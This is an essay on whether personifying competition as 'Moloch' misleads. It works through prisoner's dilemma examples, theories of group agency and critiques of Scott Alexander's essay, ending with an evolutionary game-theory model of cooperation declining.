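# Treating competition as an agent: the objection to the Moloch metaphor

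## What the Moloch metaphor is, and three objections to it

Moloch is a name for competition that pushes everyone in it to give up something they value and leaves them all worse off. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the word this meaning in a 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch", and other writers on technology and society took it up. In older use, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed their children, so people who borrow the name speak of what Moloch wants, and of feeding or beating him. Critics object that competition is not an agent and cannot want anything. Some add that using one name for many situations explains none of them, or that blaming a god excuses the people who made the decisions.

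### The trap in numbers

The Moloch metaphor describes multipolar traps, in which each of several competitors does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to act otherwise. The smallest example has two competitors, such as two shops. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call it the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners.

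Suppose two bakeries stand on the same street and each owner must decide whether to open on Sundays. Both would like the day off. If both close, customers buy their bread on Saturday, and each owner gets 3 points, counting money and rest together. If only one opens, she takes the other's customers as well and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both open, they split the same trade as before but lose their Sundays, so each gets 1. In the table, A's points come first.

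| | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A opens** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B closes, A gets 3 points by closing and 5 by opening. If B opens, A gets 0 by closing and 1 by opening. A does better by opening whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both open and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both closed. Both shops opening is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither owner can do better by changing only her own choice. It is the only one in this game. Both closing is not an equilibrium, because either owner would gain 2 points by opening while the other stayed closed.

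According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the exact payoffs don't matter as long as their order is, from highest to lowest, defecting alone, joint restraint, joint defection, and showing restraint alone. The argument also requires each player to know only her own payoffs, according to the same entry, which bears on all talk of Moloch. Neither baker has to wish the other harm, or even know what the other prefers. Yet both end up with their third-best outcome of four, which neither aimed at.

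The trap is also easier to escape than it looks. If the town fines a bakery 3 points for opening on a Sunday, opening alone brings 2 instead of 5, opening together brings −2, and each baker does better closed whatever her rival does. Repeating the game can also keep both bakeries closed, even without a fine. Suppose both bakers stay closed until one of them opens, and from then on both open every Sunday. If p is the chance that another Sunday follows, keeping to the arrangement brings an expected 3/(1 − p) points, and breaking it brings 5 + p/(1 − p). Once p reaches one half, breaking it brings no more than keeping to it. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, described this strategy in comments on an experiment by Flood and Dresher, in which two of their colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two did not simply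 defect throughout.

### From the god to Alexander

The Hebrew Bible condemns Israelites for burning their children, and several passages connect the practice with Molek, or Moloch. Some scholars take Molek for a Canaanite god. In *Child Sacrifice in Ancient Israel*, the biblical scholar Heath Dewrell (2017) instead reads some of the passages as referring to children offered "as a mōlek-offering", a type of rite with the same name in the Punic colonies (Carthage and related settlements). If that is right, readers turned a practice into a person long before anyone did so with competition. In modern English the word came to mean anything that demands a terrible sacrifice, and the Beat poet Allen Ginsberg used it in that sense in "Howl" (1955). The linguist Mark Liberman counts 39 uses in the second part of the poem in *Moloch's bargain*, a Language Log post from October 2025. Ginsberg's Moloch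 has "running money" for blood and armies for fingers, and EBSCO's *Howl by Allen Ginsberg* gives a common reading of him as a symbol of capitalism and the military-industrial complex. According to Liberman, Ginsberg got the idea from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. Alexander took Moloch from Ginsberg and used him to answer the wider question of who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it.

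### Treating a pattern as a thing, and a thing as a person

Personification is speaking of something that is not a person as if it had wishes, plans or a will, as in "the sea is angry" or "the engine refuses to start". Reification is treating an abstraction or a pattern of human relations as a real thing with powers of its own, as when someone pictures "the economy" as a machine that stands apart from the people who buy, sell and work. The sociologist Frédéric Vandenberghe, in *Reification*, calls reification the inverse of personification, since it turns human affairs into things rather than things into persons. In practice the two tend to occur together. The bakers' street contains only people's choices, each reasonable given the others. Somebody first treats these choices as a single thing, "competition", and then speaks of it as if it had an appetite.

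Karl Marx and his followers saw reification as more than a mistake in wording. When people produce goods for sale, Marx argued, they deal with one another through the prices of those goods, and relations between people come to look like relations between products. In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 from the manuscripts Marx left at his death, Marx mocked the idea that capital earns interest and land earns rent by their own nature, describing a world in which "Monsieur le Capital and Madame la Terre" go about like ghosts. Rent is a share of the product, and it goes to the landlord rather than the land. Marx credited the classical economists with seeing through this "personification of things and conversion of production relations into entities", though he thought even the best of them fell back into it.

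In *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat* (1923), the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukacs extended the argument from goods to the whole of life under capitalism. He wrote that a relation between people "takes on the character of a thing", and that a man faces his own labour as something that controls him. An individual can learn the laws of the market and profit from them, according to Lukacs, but cannot change the process by his own activity.

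Marx and Lukacs were therefore not saying that people imagine the pressure. A baker who closes on her own gets 0, and the street stays open on Sundays. She would be mistaken to think that the power over her belongs to anything other than her rival, their customers and the rules they all trade under. Vandenberghe also warns the critics that sociologists have never agreed on what is ultimately real in society, so one of them can call almost any general term a reification. Pointing out that a writer has used an abstract noun settles very little, and the critic still has to show what the noun has hidden.

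### When it makes sense to speak of an agent

Personification can be a good method of prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called this method the intentional stance. One treats an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow its circuits, but can predict that it will not take the knight, because it "knows" that the capture would lose it a rook and "wants" to avoid that. The stance also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. An engineer who understands the thermostat can do without such talk, but Dennett thought it a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for the rest of us.

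Dennett also described a case in which the method is worthless. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Saying after the event that Moloch wanted the bakeries open is worthless for the same reason. The metaphor is of some use if asking beforehand what Moloch would take next leads someone to foresee that the bakers will start opening at five in the morning, though the table of payoffs might have led to the same prediction.

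Philosophers disagree about whether successful prediction is enough to make something an agent. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense, so Moloch would really have goals if treating it as an agent gave good enough predictions. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treats good prediction only as evidence of agency. On his view, an agent must meet conditions that he and Philip Pettit set out in a 2011 book. It must have states that represent how things are (its beliefs) and states that represent how it would like them to be (its desires or goals), and it must be able to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit regard these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient.

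A company can meet these conditions. Suppose one of the bakeries belongs to a chain. The chain has sales figures and forecasts that its managers treat as the company's view of the facts, even if some of them privately doubt the numbers. Its board has adopted a target. Its procedures turn the figures, forecasts and target into orders to staff, so when the figures change, the company's conduct changes too. List adds that social scientists cannot make sense of what firms do without treating them as agents, which he takes as a provisional reason to believe they are agents.

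Prices in the street's bread market respond to what bakers and customers know, but normally no body forms a view of the market as a whole, sets a goal for it and acts when the goal isn't being met. List excludes unorganised collections, such as the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, because calling them an agent explains nothing further. On his account, even striking together does not by itself make workers a new agent. The bakers could create one by forming a cartel with a committee that watched sales, fixed a common price and punished members who undercut it. The cartel would then have beliefs, a goal and the means to pursue it.

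This affects who can be blamed. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. Cases like this lead List to argue for holding the company itself responsible, as well as the members who carried out its decisions, authorised them or designed its procedures. Treating a company as an agent can therefore identify a responsible party that blame would otherwise miss. Calling a market Moloch only appears to do the same, because a court cannot summon a market.

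### The three objections

The goals objection is that competition has no goals, so saying what Moloch "wants" is false or misleading. A critic would fault the sentence "Moloch wants both bakeries open on Sundays." Both bakers rank that outcome third out of four, and by List and Pettit's conditions the competition between them has no preferences at all. A defender can point to the thermostat and answer that everyone understands the shorthand. I'd accept that answer only from a speaker who could restate the sentence in terms of payoffs when asked.

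According to the cause objection, Moloch names no single cause and therefore explains nothing. On this view, "The bakers lost their Sundays because of Moloch" fails as an explanation even if the listener doesn't take the god literally. It leaves out that Sunday opening only moves trade from one shop to the other, and that the town has no closing rule. If either fact changed, the trap might disappear. For instance, if Sunday brought enough new customers, both bakers might gain by opening. Defenders can reply that general names are useful, as when doctors speak of infection although the germs differ. That is true, but doctors can say what infections have in common and how to tell them from poisoning. Writers who invoke Moloch can do the same in some cases but not in others.

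The responsibility objection is that blaming Moloch hides the choices of particular people and organisations. For example, "Moloch made the chain call its staff in on Sundays" omits the directors who voted for Sunday work and could have voted against it at some cost to the company. A baker who would be bankrupt within a month has a better excuse than a chain that would have missed a growth target. The sentence also omits people outside the competition, such as a landlord whose leases require Sunday opening. Any other directors may have voted the same way, but somebody has to check whether they would have.

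A sentence can avoid one of these objections and still be open to another. "The market punished the baker who stayed closed" is harmless shorthand as far as goals are concerned, because nobody thinks the market bore her a grudge. The cause is also clear enough, since her customers went to the shop that was open. But the sentence misleads about blame if her rival had been selling below cost to drive her out. "The directors fed their workers' Sundays to Moloch" makes an extravagant claim about goals but leaves no doubt about who was responsible. "Sunday opening resulted from competitive pressure" attributes no goals to competition, yet it explains the cause no better than the name Moloch would, and it leaves out the directors. Removing the god's name answers at most the first objection, so the eight cases that follow are tested against all three, including the cases that mention no god.

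## Scott Alexander's essay of 2014: figure of speech or explanation?

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) retells a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a parody religion. A man named Malaclypse complains to the goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that, if it is what they want to do. He protests that nobody wants it and everybody hates it. She answers, "Oh. Well, then stop."

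The goddess speaks to humanity as if it were one person, who could stop. Malaclypse can only stop doing his own share, and he may suffer for it while the rest carry on. When Alexander asks who keeps the system going, his answer is Moloch. He also shortens the question to "what does it?", and anyone who asks that has already assumed an agent. Alexander credits the shorter question to a work by C. S. Lewis, but Mark Liberman could not find the work and concluded in a comment at Language Log that the credit was probably a joke.

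Alexander acknowledges that nobody literally believes in the demon, but he writes that "Moloch" is a powerful answer because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent." Take his example of sweatshops that compete on price. If a god were running the industry, we would expect somebody in it to share the god's wish for underpaid workers. The owner may well want to pay more, but he would have to raise his prices and would lose customers to cheaper rivals. The customers want cheap shirts and have nothing against the people who sew them. After looking for a villain and finding none, the reader is ready to accept an explanation without one.

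Most of the essay's fourteen examples fit this defence. Moloch hardly appears in them, apart from the lines by Ginsberg that Alexander puts in brackets between examples. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists all fourteen as "bad equilibria" without using the god to explain them. The wiki entry *Moloch* on the forum LessWrong likewise first calls him a personification and then describes a bad Nash equilibrium.

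One of the essay's fourteen examples includes figures. A lake holds 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's pollution costs every farm, itself included, $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each makes $700. A farmer who then switches his off makes $999, while the others drop to $699. Running a filter costs a farmer $300 and saves him $1 whatever the others do, so the farmers switch their filters off one after another.

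The contrast misleads when someone is to blame, because a reader who has learned from the image that systems have no agents may not look for that person. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a passage-by-passage reply on the blog Nintil, Artir points out that one of the essay's fourteen examples, government subsidies to corporations, has obvious supporters in the corporations and the people who work for them. He also suspects that sweatshop owners don't care very much about their workers. If so, low wages are partly what the owners prefer, and no agreement among them would raise pay.

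### A country without a dictator

Alexander's purest example is an imaginary country where every citizen must give himself strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone skips the shocks, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them, all the others must unite to kill him. Everyone hates the rules, but each citizen expects the others to enforce them, so he takes the shocks, and would join in a killing, to stay alive. Alexander developed the example from a passing remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a dystopia with no dictator.

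No agent is needed to explain the country, but its trap differs from the one on the lake. A fish farmer gains by switching off his filter even if he is certain that everyone else will keep theirs on. A citizen who was certain that nobody would punish him would throw away his electrodes. The country therefore has two equilibria. In one, everybody takes the shocks and enforces the rules, and in the other nobody does either. The farmers need a change in incentives, such as a fine, while the citizens need only all become confident at the same time that the killing has stopped. Calling both traps Moloch doesn't help identify which remedy to try.

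On Nintil, Artir describes how enforcement in the country might collapse. At dinner, somebody tells his family that the system is nonsense. They are supposed to kill him, but they agree with him, and relatives don't expect one another to carry out such a rule. Now they all know that they agree. Each of them talks to a friend, the friends talk to their friends, and eventually nobody enforces anything. Artir admits that he has added families and friendships to Alexander's set-up, but he thinks this is justified because real countries have them.

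How far this gets depends on the listeners. If each conversation carries a 1 per cent risk of an informer, a chain of 100 conversations has about a 37 per cent chance of escaping notice. A secret police exists to raise the risk in each conversation. The nearest real cases Artir can think of are religious sects and regimes like North Korea, where the people in charge control what everyone else knows. The imaginary country is a good proof that hated rules can survive without a ruler, but it leaves out the rulers of the regimes that most resemble it.

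### The river and the casino

Alexander compares real institutions to a river. He argues that one can predict a civilisation's institutions by assuming that people obey incentives, just as one can survey dry land and predict where a river will one day run, assuming only that water obeys gravity. Nobody designed the river for beauty or the institutions for justice. People can change the incentives, as they can dig canals to redirect a river, but only when they have an incentive to do so.

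The image of water running downhill involves no will, so the goals objection doesn't apply to it. Alexander uses it to explain Caesars Palace, the casino in Las Vegas, and says that the entrepreneur behind it was "just filling in the ghostly lines with real concrete." But this image leaves less room for human choice than the god does, because a person can at least refuse a god's bargain, while the course of water is fixed by the terrain.

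Artir argues at Nintil that if the strong version of the claim were true, people with the same incentives would behave alike, and he doubts that Finland's incentives would turn Liberia into a Nordic paradise. He adds that people also change institutions simply because they want a problem solved. If Alexander counted that wish as an incentive, every motive would count as one, and "people obey incentives" would no longer predict anything. His casino example doesn't help, because he gives it decades after the casino opened, while his analogy is to predicting a river's course before the rain.

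The casino is also an odd thing to blame on a trap, because competitors who all sacrifice something they value play little part in Alexander's explanation of it. He traces Las Vegas to a quirk of the brain that makes slightly losing bets feel like slightly winning ones, to uneven regulation, and to Schelling points, the options people settle on because each expects the others to. Yet he ends the passage by saying that in Las Vegas he saw Moloch.

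Artir thinks the name Moloch lumps together several different problems. He attributes the casino to the imperfections of human biology, the prisoner's dilemma to perverse incentives, and the dollar auction to ignorance. In a dollar auction, people bid for a one-dollar bill under rules that can lead them to pay far more than a dollar. His solution to the auction is for one person to explain the rules before the bidding starts. That would not help the fish farmers, who already understand their situation. This is the cause objection with examples, and the essay has no good answer to it.

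### Three sentences without the god

Elsewhere Alexander writes as if competition had intentions or were solely in charge. For example, he considers a bargain in which other intelligences take over nearly the whole universe and leave humanity a small preserve. He writes that Moloch can't agree even to that, because competition and optimisation are blind, idiotic processes which "fully intend to deny us even one lousy galaxy." Blind processes cannot intend anything, and the contradiction is presumably deliberate. Without it, the sentence might make the same argument this way: "Competitors who spare a galaxy will lose ground to competitors who don't, and nobody can bind them all to spare it." With this version, a reader can also ask how much ground a competitor would lose by sparing one galaxy, and why nobody could enforce the treaty.

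Alexander writes that the universe's current rulers, whom he calls Moloch among other names, "want us dead, and with us everything we value." The same claim can be made plainly, without the alarm, by saying that unchecked competition will probably end in a world without people or anything they care about.

It also loses the suggestion that somebody means us harm, which Alexander's own account of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia contradicts. The plantation has to keep up the quality of its coffee or Americans won't buy it, and it has to offer tolerable wages or Ethiopians won't work there. The harm begins when giving these people what they value is no longer the most profitable choice. His examples are a toxic pesticide that the customers don't know about and a baby boom that leaves five workers competing for each job. Until the baby boom, the plantation paid its workers tolerable wages, which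 an enemy who wanted them dead would not have done.

The third sentence is "Business practices are set by Moloch, no one else has any choice." A plain version would be "Where competition is so intense that any firm with higher costs fails, an owner can choose only between low wages and closing down." This claim depends on its opening condition, which Alexander had just supplied when he wrote that capitalists are sometimes greedy and at other times merely caught in competition of that intensity. The Moloch version omits the condition, so it covers business in general.

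Suppose a factory sells shirts at $10 each and spends $2 of that on wages. A 10 per cent raise would cost it 20 cents a shirt. If the factory makes a profit of 5 cents a shirt and cannot charge more, the raise will ruin it. If it makes $1, the owner could grant the raise and keep 80 cents. "No one else has any choice" is therefore true only in the first case, and anyone with access to the accounts can look up the profit per shirt.

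On the blog Nintil, Artir replies to the sentence: "Business practices are not set by Moloch, they are set by people." Artir argues that perfect competition exists only in textbooks. Makers of cathode ray tubes, which were used in old televisions, faced falling demand and should have driven each other out of business. They were able to choose instead to form a cartel and cut production in an orderly way, whatever their customers thought of it.

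### Does one enemy call for one ruler?

Near the end, Alexander writes, "Only another god can kill Moloch." He means a superintelligent machine that shares human values, "a Gardener over the entire universe." Earlier he was less sure. He described a trade-off between tyranny, which risks a Stalin, and a freedom in which people fall into every trap, and called it a really hard problem. In an essay about the wish to bring everything under control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that Alexander seems to have picked a side by the end.

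Alexander's argument for the gardener does not require treating competition as an enemy. He says four things now keep traps from consuming everything: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Beings that can copy themselves will use up the spare resources, machines that never sleep will not be bound by the old physical limits, and a firm with robots will not need to please workers. That leaves coordination, but any group that coordinates still has to compete with the groups outside it, so only a power without rivals can escape the traps. A country that bans dangerous research, for example, may lose to one that doesn't. Even an absolute king, whom Alexander describes as free of Moloch, has rival kings, as well as generals and officials whose support he must keep.

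This argument doesn't require the traps to be one thing or to want anything. On the claim that there is no other way, Carlsmith refers to "extremely similar rhetoric" in a 2004 paper by Bostrom, published ten years before Alexander's essay. Artir, writing at Nintil, also grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he rejects the premises.

The trap by itself supports a much weaker conclusion, as the lake example shows. Artir has the fish farmers sign a contract that binds nobody until all 1,000 have signed, after which a court enforces it. Each farmer then chooses between making nothing and making $700 a month, and a fine removes the gain from cheating later. A stubborn farmer might refuse to sign until each of the others paid him some amount P. He would end up with 700 + 999P dollars and the others with 700 − P each, so the total would still be $700,000. For any P below 700,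 the others would be better off paying him than living with the polluted lake. The farmers need a court, but it only needs authority over the lake. Countries in an arms race have no court above them, so Alexander still has to show that treaties, repeated dealings and shared norms will all fail. Artir bets on many overlapping institutions of this kind, together with a little altruism.

A single power doesn't have to be a gardener either. The usual term for such a power is a singleton, and Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* includes cases with nobody in charge as well as rulers and machines. A singleton could form if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if one self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere and its followers favoured one another. Ending competition also doesn't guarantee a good result. If the shock country's rules covered the whole world, the world would be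 close to a singleton of this kind, with one code that everybody enforces on everybody else.

The best case for a single ruler comes from contests that are not traps. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so all have a reason to want an agreement. His example of the second kind is a race to colonise space against "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Rivals with a use for the galaxy would not, so they could fall behind, and they can't bargain with the locusts because the locusts like burning galaxies. Carlsmith thinks Alexander does not distinguish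 these situations adequately.

The essay's island of rats supports his point. Some of the rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, more of their young survive, and after some generations no rat makes art. The rats who loved art lost out, but they are dead, and their successors have no reason to agree to bring it back. The successors may be hungry and might welcome an agreement to have fewer young, but only somebody with power over them could restore the art. This argument for a gardener does not depend on the prisoner's dilemma. But because the essay calls both problems Moloch, readers can mistake familiar evidence that rivals often fail to cooperate for evidence that cooperation would not be enough.

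The remaining premise is that unchecked competition gradually destroys everything people value. Millidge replies in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that human values came out of evolutionary competition. This makes it hard to believe that competition only destroys, though it doesn't guarantee that more competition would preserve those values.

### Myth, and what readers did with it

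A defender of the essay can say that the objection takes a myth too literally. Alexander opens by warning the reader, in words borrowed from Ginsberg, to expect visions, omens and hallucinations. Before the passage on Las Vegas, he says he is leaving "boring game theory stuff" for something close to a mystical experience. He calls evolution a "blind idiot alien god", and the hero of his ending is Elua, a god of flowers and free love from a series of fantasy novels. A Harvard course website lists the text as part sociology and part "neoreligious manifesto". Richard Ngo also used myth in his reply, *Meditations on Mot*, in which another Canaanite god, Mot, stands for missing technology.

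This excuses "want us dead", which follows several pages about gods and monsters, but not the sentence about business practices. That sentence comes directly after a careful economic claim, in a discussion of coffee, wages and greed, and readers have no sign that the economic explanation has ended.

The better defence is that the image gets people to act. In *But actually, egregores*, a post named after an occult term for a being made of a group's shared thoughts, kylescot describes understanding ideas such as Malthusian traps without changing much in daily life. Only after picturing these processes as a "Big Bad" that might "Get Me" did the writer start to take social media habits more seriously. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now teaches about game theory and risk, makes a similar case on Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume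 us all* (2023). She finds it useful to have "a bad guy with a name and a face", and the host, Spencer Greenberg, agrees that people rally more readily against an enemy than against an abstract problem. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Meditations on Moloch*, one reader says the name fundamentally changed their view of the world, while another reports being "a bit confused".

These reports come from a handful of people, mostly admirers, and none of them tried a plain account of the same length for comparison. The report by kylescot is the most informative, because the theory came first and the change of habits followed only after the personification. This is some evidence that the image motivates people, but not that it describes the world correctly.

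The same reports also show how the image can lead people to excuse others too easily. The commenter whose view had changed concluded that much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one". kylescot thinks blaming TikTok's executives for addictive videos is misplaced, since they belong to a wider system of incentives, and recommends forgiving a health insurer's employees while staying on guard against the system. That is a decent way to treat the clerk who answers the phone, but it is too generous to whoever wrote the policy on refusing claims. The post concedes that the idea is an "obviously abusable instance of agent detection", the human habit of seeing somebody behind events.

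On Clearer Thinking, Boeree puts more blame on individuals. She says that a trap often needs a few people self-interested enough to do the harmful thing first. Her example is Instagram's beauty filters, which made her dislike photographs of herself that she had been happy with before. Once some influencers used the filters and gained followers, others found it hard to hold out. The example also involves a company, which put the filters in the app.

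## Richard Ngo's invented god of missing technology, and a reply from evolutionary game theory

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the cause objection to Moloch at length in *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue he published in December 2023. Two old friends, Carl and Allen, discuss why the world contains so much suffering. Carl blames an ancient Canaanite god whose name begins with M. Allen, who has read Alexander, guesses Moloch, but Carl means Mot, the god of death, famine and drought. Carl uses Mot to stand for the technology that people lack.

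Carl sees Mot everywhere, including in diseases that nobody can cure yet, in children growing up poor, and in the absence of miles-high skyscrapers and trees bred to light the streets. Allen would like the missing technology too, but he objects to the god. He says no single force holds technology back, because people start without it and have to work hard to get it. If an agency stifles research, one can blame overregulation without mentioning Mot. Carl agrees with all this and asks why the same objections don't apply to Moloch, since people start without coordination as well.

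Allen suggests that some coordination failures are so blatant that they look like the work of an enemy. Carl replies that people carried loads for millennia before anyone made a wheel, and that the Romans built toy steam engines without starting an industrial revolution. Allen points out that wheels were of little use before good roads, and steam engines before large coal mines. But that means people were stuck in a local trap, and Allen has just denied that an obstacle to technology should be personified as a god.

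Allen also says that Moloch is a state of mind people share when they pretend they are going to cooperate. Carl says the same of Mot, which people share when they ridicule new ideas. Finally, Allen argues that people could simply agree to act together, whereas nobody can conjure up an invention. Carl calls "we could just agree" a "particularly seductive appeal to magic". He thinks Allen has it backwards, because people have been conjuring up inventions for centuries, while trust and competent government have been hard to improve or even preserve.

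### Science, engineering and security

Carl blames Alexander's idea of coordination for making Moloch seem more convincing than Mot. In Alexander's view, the opposite of a trap is a garden with one gardener, which puts every society on a single scale with Moloch at one end and a dictator at the other. Carl offers three comparisons to show how much this leaves out.

Coordination, like science, depends on ideas that seem alien until somebody has had them. Most people in history would have found democracy and free speech deeply counterintuitive. Carl thinks the limited liability company, which lets people invest in a business without risking more than they put in, did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine. He argues that if we don't blame Mot for the hard labour people did before steam engines, we shouldn't blame Moloch for the distrust between investors before limited liability companies.

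It is also like large-scale engineering, where a good idea is only the beginning. Most of a century passed between the first commercial steam engine and James Watt's design. People who already know which agreement they want still have to win over everyone it affects, settle on common standards, make sure each party knows what the others have accepted, and fix the agreement when it goes wrong. The fish farmers' contract looks easy because the example leaves this work out.

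Carl's last comparison is with security, because a tool for getting people to act together is also useful to whoever seizes it. Fascist and communist despots both gained power by praising cooperation, and fascism is named after the fasces, a bundle of sticks that are stronger together than apart. People who resist a plan for coordination may have this in mind, so calling them defectors is too simple. This is a particular problem for Alexander's gardener, because if the wrong party took control of a ruler over the entire universe, nobody would be left to intervene.

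Carl then looks again at Las Vegas, where Alexander saw Moloch. One could equally see the coordinating power of modern capitalism there, or a constitution that sensibly lets one major city permit what nearly all the others ban. One could also see restraint, since Las Vegas prevents almost all of the countless ways to take money from befuddled tourists. Or one could notice the thousands of employees who work harder than keeping their jobs requires.

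Allen's remaining defence is that blaming Moloch stops people from blaming each other. Carl accepts this as progress, because it moves people some way from conflict theory, which treats social problems as struggles against bad people, towards mistake theory, which treats them as problems that people have not yet worked out how to solve. But Moloch is still an enemy, and an enemy invites people to look for a single blow that will kill it and restore harmony. Carl thinks discord is normal and that people get out of it only by designing institutions. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry, because people need something to stir them, but he would "get rid of Moloch as a causal node in our ontologies", by which he means that Moloch is not a reason why the world is one way rather than another.

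I think Carl is right about the name but too quick to dismiss a lack as a cause. Lack of blood is a good explanation for a patient's death if the hospital had blood in its refrigerator and nobody fetched it, but a poor one if the patient died in 1500, when no doctor knew how to give a transfusion. Similarly, the lack of a contract explains a polluted lake if the farmers never drew one up even though a court was ready to enforce it. It explains much less if nobody had yet thought of courts. The absence of a remedy can be a cause if the remedy was available, but then a useful explanation specifies the remedy.

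### What Ngo's readers objected to

The most thorough critic in the LessWrong comments points out that "coordination" can mean any pattern in what people do together, or acting together in a way that serves them well. The polluting fish farmers are coordinated in the first sense, since a market guides what each of them does, but their lake is still a coordination failure. Las Vegas shows that capitalism can organise people on a huge scale, just as a peacock's tail shows the power of sexual selection, but neither shows whether the result is good. This distinction refutes Carl's praise of capitalism in Las Vegas. It is a weaker objection to his remark about restraint, because protecting tourists from robbery does serve them well.

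The same reader says the meaning of "technology" also shifts. At first it covers wheels, skyscrapers and vaccines, and later it includes companies and constitutions. Carl's claim that technology is easier to improve than coordination makes sense only with the narrower meaning. The reader also doubts the claim, and would accept it only once voting reform had received the kind of money that goes into nuclear fusion.

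The same comment argues that coordination failures lead to technological ones. Which technologies people build depends on how they make decisions together, so a society that coordinated well would get the inventions it wanted and avoid the ones it didn't. If that is right, Moloch and Mot are not on a par, because overcoming Moloch would go a long way towards overcoming Mot. But technology also affects coordination. A contract among 1,000 fish farms is worth little unless somebody can tell when a farmer has switched off his filter, which may require a cheap sensor that nobody has invented.

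Another reader would rather divide Mot into smaller gods and kill them one at a time. The god of smallpox is nearly dead, and so is the god who kept people from flying. The suggestion is playful, but it answers part of the cause objection, because smallpox has one cause and one remedy, and people can tell when they have beaten it.

A more important difference, which Carl mentions only in passing, is that people who break an agreement to coordinate gain an advantage over those who keep it. On the lake, a farmer who breaks a working agreement gains $299 a month. Technology can decay through neglect, but hardly anyone profits from forgetting how to make a wheel. So although coordination is missing at the start, as technology is, it also tends to break down once people have it.

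### A population that slides towards defection

A later reply to Ngo gives this tendency a mathematical form. Jonah Wilberg (2025), in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, argues that Alexander was mainly describing one process, and that readers have mistaken Moloch for a label for separate problems. The evidence is two passages where Alexander sums up his examples by saying that competitors who sacrifice a value for an advantage prosper, those who refuse die out, and this continues until nothing is left to sacrifice. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players choose once, and a player who shows restraint alone gets a low score, but nobody dies out.

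Wilberg concludes that the passages describe selection. Three of Alexander's examples fit this reading well: the rats who lose their art, the firms that pay fair wages and go out of business, and the cancer cells that multiply until they kill the body. Wilberg admits that no single model would fit all of Alexander's examples.

The wiki entry *Moloch* also mixes the two ideas. It defines Moloch by a bad Nash equilibrium, but then describes scientists who must spend more and more time on grant applications because one who refused would soon lose his place to one who didn't. The distinction matters in practice because scientists who write applications out of calculated self-interest might all agree to write fewer. But if the system removes those who write too few, persuading one scientist to stop would only end his career.

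Wilberg's model is the prisoner's dilemma played by a very large population. Each player is either a cooperator or a defector for life, players meet in random pairs, and those with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. The bakeries' payoffs can serve as an example: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Here the numbers measure only how fast each type multiplies, rather than the owners' money and rest combined.

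Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and gets 3, and otherwise gets 0, so cooperators average 3x. Defectors average 5x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which is 1 + x more than cooperators at any x. The population average is x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x), or 1 + 3x − x².

The rest follows from the replicator equation, a formula for how the share of each strategy grows or shrinks with its relative success. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, place it at the centre of traditional evolutionary game theory. To find how fast a strategy's share is changing, one multiplies the share by the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population's average. For the cooperators this gives

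dx/dt = x[3x − (1 + 3x − x²)] = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

The result is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any mixed start. If they begin at 90 per cent, the rate is −0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9, or −0.171. Their share falls to about 0.88 after a tenth of a unit of time and about 0.86 after another tenth. The decline is fastest when x is near 0.58 and slows once few cooperators are left to exploit. In the exact solution, x²/(1 − x²) shrinks by a factor of about 7.4 in each unit of time.

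| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.81 | 3.42 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.30 |

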